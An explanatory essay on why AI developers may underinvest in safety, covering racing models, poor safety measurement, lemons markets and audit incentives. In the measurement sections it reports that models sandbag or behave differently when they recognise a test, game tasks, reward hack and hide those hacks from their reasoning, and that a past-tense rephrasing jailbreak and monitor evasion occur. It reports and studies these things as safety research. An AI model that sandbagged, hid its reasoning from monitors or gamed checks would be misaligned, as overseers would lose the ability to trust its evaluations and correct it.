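Suppose a new method for catching deceptive models would cost $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $30million. The total savings would be $150 million, but no single developer would pay for the work on its own. The inventor could try to sell licences, but rivals can use a published idea for free, and they cannot judge a secret one until they have seen it.

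Developers can also wait for others to discover what is safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when companies release AI products whose safety is uncertain. Some companies hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost, and too few enter the market. Where being first brings a large advantage, companies instead release their products too early. This is more likely when their technologies are similar.

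The free-rider argument is weaker if one company's accident would hurt the whole industry. A disaster at a rival could bring strict regulation for all developers, or kill everyone, so a developer gains when its rivals adopt its safety methods. Publishing safety research also helps a developer recruit researchers. These benefits may be why companies publish so much of it without being paid to.

Copying also matters less for some kinds of safety work than for others. A filter tuned to one company's model is of little use to anyone else, so the company keeps most of the benefit. General methods for understanding or controlling models are easier to transfer, so underinvestment in them should be worse.

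### Cutting precautions to win

Racing can reduce safety even if a developer expects to suffer fully from any disaster it causes. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

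A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, each team has to balance two effects. If it reduces safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The effects cancel out when

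se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

If this formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams, greater enmity and a bigger advantage from taking risks (a lower μ) all reduce safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

More information makes the race more dangerous. With the same values of μ and e, the formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

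| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind reduces its precautions to stay ahead. More competitors can increase the danger, but they reduce it if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

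Later work qualified the result about information. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, teams that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which falling behind led human participants to make less safe choices.

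### More companies in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model each team chooses its precautions directly. Speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it.

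If more companies share the same total resources, they devote more of the total to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

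Suppose three companies race for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 500. The probability of catastrophe is 30% if all three race and 28% if one drops out. A company that stays in has a one-third chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is about 23 − 150 = −127. If it drops out, its expected payoff is −140. It therefore stays in, although all three would be better off if nobody raced.

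In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan models the race between the United States and China in a similar way. He concludes that even a serious accident short of catastrophe would not stop the two countries, because each would still want to win.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving companies more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded market, but may make it safer in a market with few companies, because each company then has enough resources to pursue both speed and safety. A compute limit could therefore reduce safety in a market with few companies.

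Economists do not agree that every extra competitor adds danger. Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, the players' risky activity threatens them all once it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two players creates the danger, but each additional one makes them less reckless, probably because a player with a smaller chance of winning has less to gain from risking its survival. How competition affects safety therefore depends on how the prize and the danger change as companies enter.

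### When rivals can slow down together

Real developers can watch each other and change course during a race, which the models by Armstrong and by Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues leave out. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The danger never falls, and may rise, as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold.

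A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it would be to race forever from the threshold.

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. Even when both firms race, their extra profit is worth more than the danger.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Pacing means keeping to the speed at which safety improves.
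- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace together, but each firm's restraint depends on what it expects from the other. If the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, it races too, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396.

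In the model, profit-seeking firms are more willing to cooperate when the danger is greater, which is one reason for optimism. But the model includes only disasters that end the firms' own profits. Widespread AI-written scams that left the developers in business would not encourage them to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about other people's losses.

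Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's new models only on release, six months after they are built. With g = 0.5, a firm that breaks an agreement to pace can build a lead equal to three months of racing before its rival notices. When danger is in the middle range and the possible hazard stays below the upper limit, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside developers so that progress becomes visible sooner.

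More information therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it usually did harm in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions only once, so a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down and see whether the other firm does the same.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), complicates this. It models two firms and assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If they learn quickly, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. A firm that thinks its rival is probably reckless never stops. The argument that firms stop in time when they can see each other's decisions immediately also holds for more than two firms.

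### How much of the race is about winning

Developers might go too fast because each ignores the danger it creates for others, or because each wants to beat its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two explanations. His model covers the same period of AI progress as his work on dividing compute.

Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capabilities research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing sooner improves a lab's odds. With three labs, finishing a year before two tied rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

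In equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total danger over the period, Λ, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is how much they discount the future per month, κ measures how much finishing early improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. With three labs, the required reduction per month is about 8.3%, or 0.083 in Λ, and has three parts:

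- 0.25% because labs prefer to receive profits sooner
- 0.50% because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds
- 7.5% because delay makes it less likely to win.

If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint profit, only the 0.25% would remain. The difference in speed is enormous:

| | Compute for capabilities research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
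|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. The contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger they add reinforce each other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. If the labs first start counting all that danger, the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the shares fall to 69% and 20%, with an average of 44%.

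The monthly figures need caution because Gan chose the value of κ that makes three racing labs spend half of their compute on capabilities research. The 7.5% is therefore the amount needed to explain the labs' speed after counting the two smaller parts, and it is not based on observations of how developers behave.

More labs make the race faster and more dangerous in Gan's main calculations. Two labs use 11% of their compute for capabilities research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. With four labs, capabilities research takes 95% of compute, leaving none for customers, and the probability rises to 81%. If each extra lab also adds its own danger, the labs may use less compute for research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

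Sharing information about capabilities slows the race if labs share everything. If every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the advantage of racing.

The model explains speed better than safety budgets. Gan fixed safety's share of compute and gave no value to serving customers. If labs in the model could choose that share freely, they would move the compute used for customers into safety, which is far from what developers do. The common rule also counts only the labs' own losses, so the pace it allows may still be too fast for society.

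More spending on safety would help, but less than it first appears. When Gan raised safety's share to 25% at every lab, the racing labs increased capabilities research to 75% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so Gan expects it to reduce some risk without slowing the race.

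Like Tsoy's model, these racing models assume that developers know how much danger they face and how to reduce it. They show that poor incentives alone could cause underinvestment, but not that they do so at real companies.

### What developers say about competition

The heads of several frontier developers describe a position much like the one in the models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but Fudenberg and Koh report that he said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

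Developers give up little by calling for regulation. Critics of government intervention warn that it could protect established companies from competition. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that developers may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits reduce the pressure on each to sacrifice safety. A company may therefore be consistent in asking for regulation while investing billions of dollars in faster development.

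Staff could push developers toward safety, because skilled researchers are scarce and those who care about safety can threaten to leave. But the 1,386 employees who signed the open letter on pacing appealed to the US government, which suggests that they did not expect their own employers to slow down alone. Many employees also own shares, so they gain if their company beats its competitors. The departure of the Superalignment team's leaders in 2024 did not stop OpenAI from disbanding the team.

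Developers make some safety promises that the law does not require. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, and most such measures remained voluntary. A developer can weaken a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The 2023 version promised to pause the training of more powerful models if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped this promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. *Time* also reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading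 the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's own policy supports the account of competitive pressure. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Gan's results partly support this. When one of three labs adopts the common rule's research share, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a rule for everyone would bring. This is still a large reduction in risk, so the model does not support the claim that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous.

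Besides citing competition, Anthropic said in its announcement that governments had acted slowly and that one company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. The policy had relied on capability thresholds, which are test results at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic had found these more ambiguous than it expected, because it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one.

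## The case that safety cannot yet be measured well enough

Many people who build safety tests think ambiguous results like Anthropic's are a general problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation gap, in which a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards.

In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Another study covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores. A hospital that compared these models by their benchmark scores could easily have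 bought a less safe one.

Better benchmarks might have caught these errors, since both kinds were common enough to find. The measurement explanation is more convincing for dangers that even a careful, well-funded tester would struggle to measure.

### Rare disasters leave no record of losses

Car insurers can estimate the cost of accidents from millions of past claims. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so they are hard for insurers to price and for developers to budget for. Testers can try to compensate by running a model many times and counting dangerous failures, but the number of trials needed grows quickly as the failures become rarer.

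Let p be the probability of a dangerous failure in one trial. If n trials are independent, the probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. The cost of ruling out a given failure rate then looks like this, with an invented price of $1 a trial:

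| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | $3,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | $3 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | $3 billion |

If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials, instead of three million, to show a failure rate below one in a million. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, because a chatbot that answered a billion requests a day could still fail dangerously up to 1,000 times a day.

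A frontier developer can easily afford $3 million, so cost alone does not excuse a failure to test at that level. But the trials also have to be independent, and it is hard to write three million distinct prompts. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 scenarios and uses software to rephrase each one 1,000 times. If outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the three million trials provide about as much information as 30,000 independent ones. The upper bound is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if all the trials were independent.

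The test prompts must also resemble those the model receives in use. Criminals search for prompts that work and share them, so a failure that affects one prompt in a billion can still cause a lot of harm.

To decide how much to spend on safety, a developer needs to know how much a given safeguard reduces the risk (η in Jones's formula), as well as an upper bound on that risk. If a safeguard halves a failure rate of one in a million, a tester would need about 46 million trials with the safeguard and as many without it, or 92 million in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The tester would expect about 23 failures with the safeguard and 46 without it.

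Some disasters cannot be tested in trials, because they would depend on interactions among many people and AI systems over months. The only direct test is to wait and see whether they happen. The public has used ChatGPT and its successors for about four years without a catastrophe. If each year counts as one trial, the formula gives an upper bound of 3/4, or three catastrophes every four years. It would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the rate was below 0.1% a year, and developers replace their models every few months.

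### How engineers avoid the arithmetic, and why AI developers cannot yet

Aircraft makers cannot fly a new plane for billions of hours before selling it, so they test parts separately and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

AI developers hope for a similar benefit from defence in depth, which uses several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If three filters each miss one dangerous request in 100, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a million. A tester could then check each filter with about 300 trials without a miss, instead of needing three million for the whole system.

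But if the same trick fools all three filters, the combined rate is still one in 100. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. An engineer can often see why two hydraulic pumps would not fail together, but researchers often cannot trace how a model gets from an input to its output. The shortcut depends on a better understanding of how models work, which more testing alone would not provide.

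### A test can find an ability but cannot rule one out

Testers can show that a model is able to plan a dangerous virus by getting it to produce a working plan, but a failure shows only that it did not do so with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. Someone else may find a better prompt soon after release. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

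In red-teaming, testers attack a model as an adversary would. The results vary with who takes part, what instructions they receive, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn against treating a red team's failure to find a danger as evidence that the danger is low. Some abilities are also unsafe to test directly, because the tester would have to ask the model to do part of the work of developing a weapon.

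Testers can also miss an ability because nobody has thought to look for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model with this ability might be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of that text. Nobody knew Gemini 3.1 Pro had the ability when it was released, because the benchmark that revealed it did not yet exist.

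This kind of doubt does not always reduce spending on safety. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards as a precaution. They had promised in advance to respond to dangerous test results, and they treated an unclear result as a reason to act. Poor measurement better explains underfunding where developers have made no such promise and managers can treat a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

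### Models that recognise a test

Safety evaluations may not show how a model usually behaves, because the model may act differently when it recognizes a test. During one test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of its alignment, and considered sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, so that OpenAI would deploy it. In several experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, models scored lower on tests of ability when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

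*Why do models task game* describes experiments on task gaming, in which a model passes a task without doing what its user wanted. DeepSeek v4 Pro's task gaming depended on its beliefs about how closely anyone was watching, how capable the grader was and whether partial success would earn points. A test that changes any of these beliefs also changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

A model that recognises tests can have a measured failure rate far below its true one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. The tester will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. If the model recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true one.

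A tester who knew how often the model recognised a test could correct for it. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and training it not to mention tests could hide the problem. Testers can also make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations. This is harder for an agent that works for hours inside a company's computer systems, because the tester has to build a convincing copy of those systems.

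Developers take seriously the problem of models recognising safety tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on whether the model noticed tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers or deliberately underperformed on them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's account of OpenAI's new guidelines, reports that the company wants its training teams to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

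### Training against a measure can ruin it

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, training AI systems on feedback about their answers made them better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. The training therefore made the evaluators' approval a less reliable measure of accuracy.

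Google reported a clear example in October 2026 that it had found in an old training run. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's checks while violating the task's intent, as when a coding model deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

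During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words, fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, according to the passage of Google's report that Cheng quotes. The share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming much more honest.

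If hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned hacks rose about fourfold, from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, discussion of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a model that people use.

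Google could discover the problem because it had a second measure, the solutions themselves. It cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Keeping a measure out of training helps it stay reliable, but the developer gives up an easy way to improve the model with it.

Budgets can create similar pressure. If managers pay for whichever safety projects most improve a score, researchers will look for methods that improve the score, and some of those methods will do little to make the model safer. A developer could then spend much more on safety, report steady progress and still have a model about as dangerous as before.

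### Benchmarks that track general ability

A safety score can mislead even when nobody has tried to game it. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability. They worked mainly at the Center for AI Safety, and one of them, Dan Hendrycks, had helped create several of the field's best-known benchmarks.

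The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They reduced these to one ability score per model using principal component analysis, a method for finding the main pattern in a table of numbers. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

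Two benchmarks that researchers had used to measure alignment correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 40% as low.

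A developer could raise such scores just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when people present general improvements like this as safety progress. Safety investment is then harder to assess, because a rising score may reflect money the developer spent on making its model more capable.

The finding has limits. Both benchmarks measure which answers people like, so smarter models unsurprisingly do better, and neither was a serious test for catastrophic risk. A high correlation also does not prove that a benchmark measures only ability. Companies that can afford to train the best models may also spend the most on safety, in which case ability and safety scores would rise together even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly. The figures describe models available in 2024, such as Llama-3 70B, and may not hold for later ones.

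An improvement in safety is still valuable when it comes from a model's greater ability. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes about drug doses, for example, which benefits patients. But greater ability also makes deliberate misuse more harmful.

Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track ability, and recommended that creators of new safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with ability. A customer or donor could then ask whether a model was safer than others of similar ability. A low correlation would show that the benchmark measured something other than ability, but that might not be safety.

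### Safety cases are still an aspiration

Since no single test is enough, some researchers want developers to combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

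A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the developer to give positive reasons for believing that its model is safe. Under a capability threshold, the developer acts if a test finds something dangerous. In a safety case, finding nothing dangerous is a weak reason unless the developer can also show that its tests would have found the danger. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring software would catch a model trying to copy itself, and support this with tests in which another team tried to get past the software.

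On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star". It thought it would be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

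The guidelines include checks on people's judgement that are meant to make up for weak measurement. According to 卜, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and then to release.

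These checks may catch careless arguments, but they cannot give a failure rate. A reviewer with a veto still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues write that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions about this before release. Two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

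### Whether developers simply haven't paid for better measurement

The obvious objection is that developers measure what they care about. They test their models thoroughly on programming and mathematics because better results attract customers and the tests help researchers choose what to work on next. If customers or courts cared as much about safety, developers would presumably pay for better safety tests too. On this view, weak incentives are enough to explain why safety is poorly measured.

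Progress in measuring reward hacking supports the objection. People and language models can both miss hacks when they judge a model's work. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, therefore adapted a leading benchmark of coding and other computer tasks by planting shortcuts that software could detect. This let researchers compare hacking rates across frontier models and study whether a warning could stop models from using shortcuts it did not describe.

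The security startup Gray Swan has also published a tracker that shows which models are especially prone to reward hacking, according to *Reward-Hacking* (2026), a German news report. Cawley (2026) wrote in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic appear to cheat much less often on complex tasks. Customers do not want to pay for a coding agent that only pretends to finish its work, so the developers had a commercial reason to reduce the cheating.

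If models that often cheat on small tasks are also more likely to cause disasters, as the headline of Cawley's article suggests, testers could estimate rare failures from common ones, using far fewer trials. But showing that the two are related would require evidence from serious failures, which are scarce. A model could also learn to avoid the shortcuts that testers plant while still using others.

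More money or new rules could produce some of the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how well current safety practices work. Developers could collect more reports without any scientific advance. They could also pay for millions more trials and give outside testers more time and better access.

Demand for measures of capability has been strong for years, but Bengio and colleagues find that benchmark results often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Developers can partly correct for this after release, when disappointed customers complain or leave. They get no such feedback about a catastrophe that has not happened, so they would probably learn less about safety than about capability from the same spending on tests.

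Money also cannot make three million rephrased prompts independent, or fit 3,000 years of experience into the months before a release. It can pay for research on how models work, which might let developers, like aircraft makers, rely less on counting failures. But nobody knows how long that research will take, and developers have to make decisions about their next models in the meantime.

Cheng pointed out in late 2026 that Anthropic's public safety roadmap had no goal for alignment, although the roadmap is meant to include some of the company's highest priorities. It did include a goal for finding jailbreaks, where success was easier to measure. Anthropic may have left out alignment because nobody there knew how to measure success in it, or because the company did not want to make a public promise that might be expensive to keep.

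## How the two explanations interact, and what evidence could separate them

The missing alignment goal in Anthropic's roadmap is hard to interpret because poor measurement and weak incentives can cause each other. A developer earns little from safety that its customers cannot check, and a developer that earns little from safety has little reason to pay for better checks.

### Buyers who cannot check will not pay

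Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Car quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of p/2 and is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than the price, so nobody buys a car at any price.

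A lemons market collapses only because sellers know more than buyers about quality. If sellers were as ignorant as buyers, they would trade at a price that reflected average quality. A developer therefore creates a lemons problem when it has seen its model fail private tests, but not when it doesn't know how safe the model is.

Safety differs from the quality of a used car because the seller can choose it. Suppose businesses would pay $100 a month for an ordinary AI agent and $130 for a safer one, which costs its developer $20 more to provide. If half the agents are safer but buyers cannot tell which, every agent sells for $115. A careful developer can then drop its extra precautions and save $20 without lowering its price. Once all of them have done so, every agent is ordinary and sells for $100. An economist who looked only at sales would conclude that buyers won't pay for safety, although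 they would have paid $30 more for precautions that cost $20.

Akerlof described several ways around the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep up sales. This moves the risk to the seller, who knows more about the product. But an indemnity does not protect outsiders, and it is worth no more than the supplier's assets.

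A test that measures only part of a system's quality may not help much. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into a Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people shop for AI systems in a simulated market. Some of the bad systems are less accurate than the good ones, while others are just as accurate but worse in another respect. Someone who saw only accuracy scores could still buy a bad system of the second kind.

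The experiment varies what buyers learn about each system and whether they know the share of bad ones, λ. A buyer who knows only λ and the price p should buy if

(1 − λ)u_H + λu_L > p,

where u_H is the benefit of a good system and u_L, a negative number, is the harm from a bad one. With invented values of $100, −$50 and a price of $20, people should keep buying until about 53% of the systems are bad. A lemons problem can therefore be serious long before sales stop.

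Tomei and colleagues treat unmeasured AI risk as a market failure that also slows adoption. They value an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty. If a project returns $10 million on average and the penalty is $8 million, the project is worth $2 million to the buyer. Evidence that halved the penalty would raise that value to $6 million. Buyers therefore have a reason to pay for tests, but only for tests of risks they would bear themselves.

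### Rewarding what can be measured

Poor measurement can distort decisions inside a company too. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. The worker cares only about total effort and will do a certain amount without a bonus. The unmeasured task is essential, so the work is worthless without it. If the employer pays any bonus for the measured task, the worker puts all their effort into that task and the employer gets nothing of value. With a fixed salary, the worker doesn't mind how the effort is divided and follows instructions. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even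 if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

AI developers measure product launches and benchmark scores, but the search for rare dangers is hard to measure. Generous bonuses for a launch could draw staff away from that search even if the company wanted both. Within safety work, a bonus for finding jailbreaks might similarly leave fewer people studying whether a model conceals its intentions.

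Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest assigning easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could pay its product staff for results and give its safety researchers fixed salaries. But the two groups would still compete for chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly found. The developer could also weaken its rewards for speed, but it would then risk falling behind its competitors.

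Rewarding the measured task does less damage if the two tasks help each other. For example, a tool that detects cheating by a coding agent may also make it easier to study deception. A bonus for reducing cheating could then increase both kinds of work.

Outside pressure can distort effort in a similar way. This is one reason Redwood Research has favoured AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it tried to cause harm. Outsiders can evaluate such limits more reliably than they can a model's goals.

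### Who pays for good audits

Somebody has to pay for better measurement, and the obvious way of paying can fail. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a market of 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good testing, which costs it 1 unit. Auditors that invest catch unsafe companies 60% of the time, and the others never do. The government can't tell which auditors have invested, but the companies can, and they decide how careful to be after seeing which kind of auditor they have.

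Suppose the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. Companies with a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses 1 unit. A poor auditor also catches nobody but breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely. A larger bounty makes no difference, because a good auditor still has nobody to catch.

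Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor 1.2 units and taking the money back from any that let unsafe behaviour through. A good auditor, whose companies behave safely, earns 0.2 units. A poor auditor, whose companies behave unsafely, loses the payment and earns nothing. In simulations where auditors and companies copy their more successful peers, many auditors invest in good testing under this scheme and almost none do under bounties. The market for good audits collapses even when only 20% of the money is in bounties.

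By contrast, an AI company that runs a bug bounty offers the reward itself and usually suffers no penalty when somebody finds a flaw, so it has less reason to adjust its behaviour to how well people search.

The better scheme still depends on measurement, because the government must discover what the auditors missed. It could learn of a data leak from victims' reports, but it might never learn that an auditor had overlooked a hidden ability, or might learn only after a catastrophe. The scheme also works less well with ten AI companies than with 50, which is a drawback when only a few developers train frontier models.

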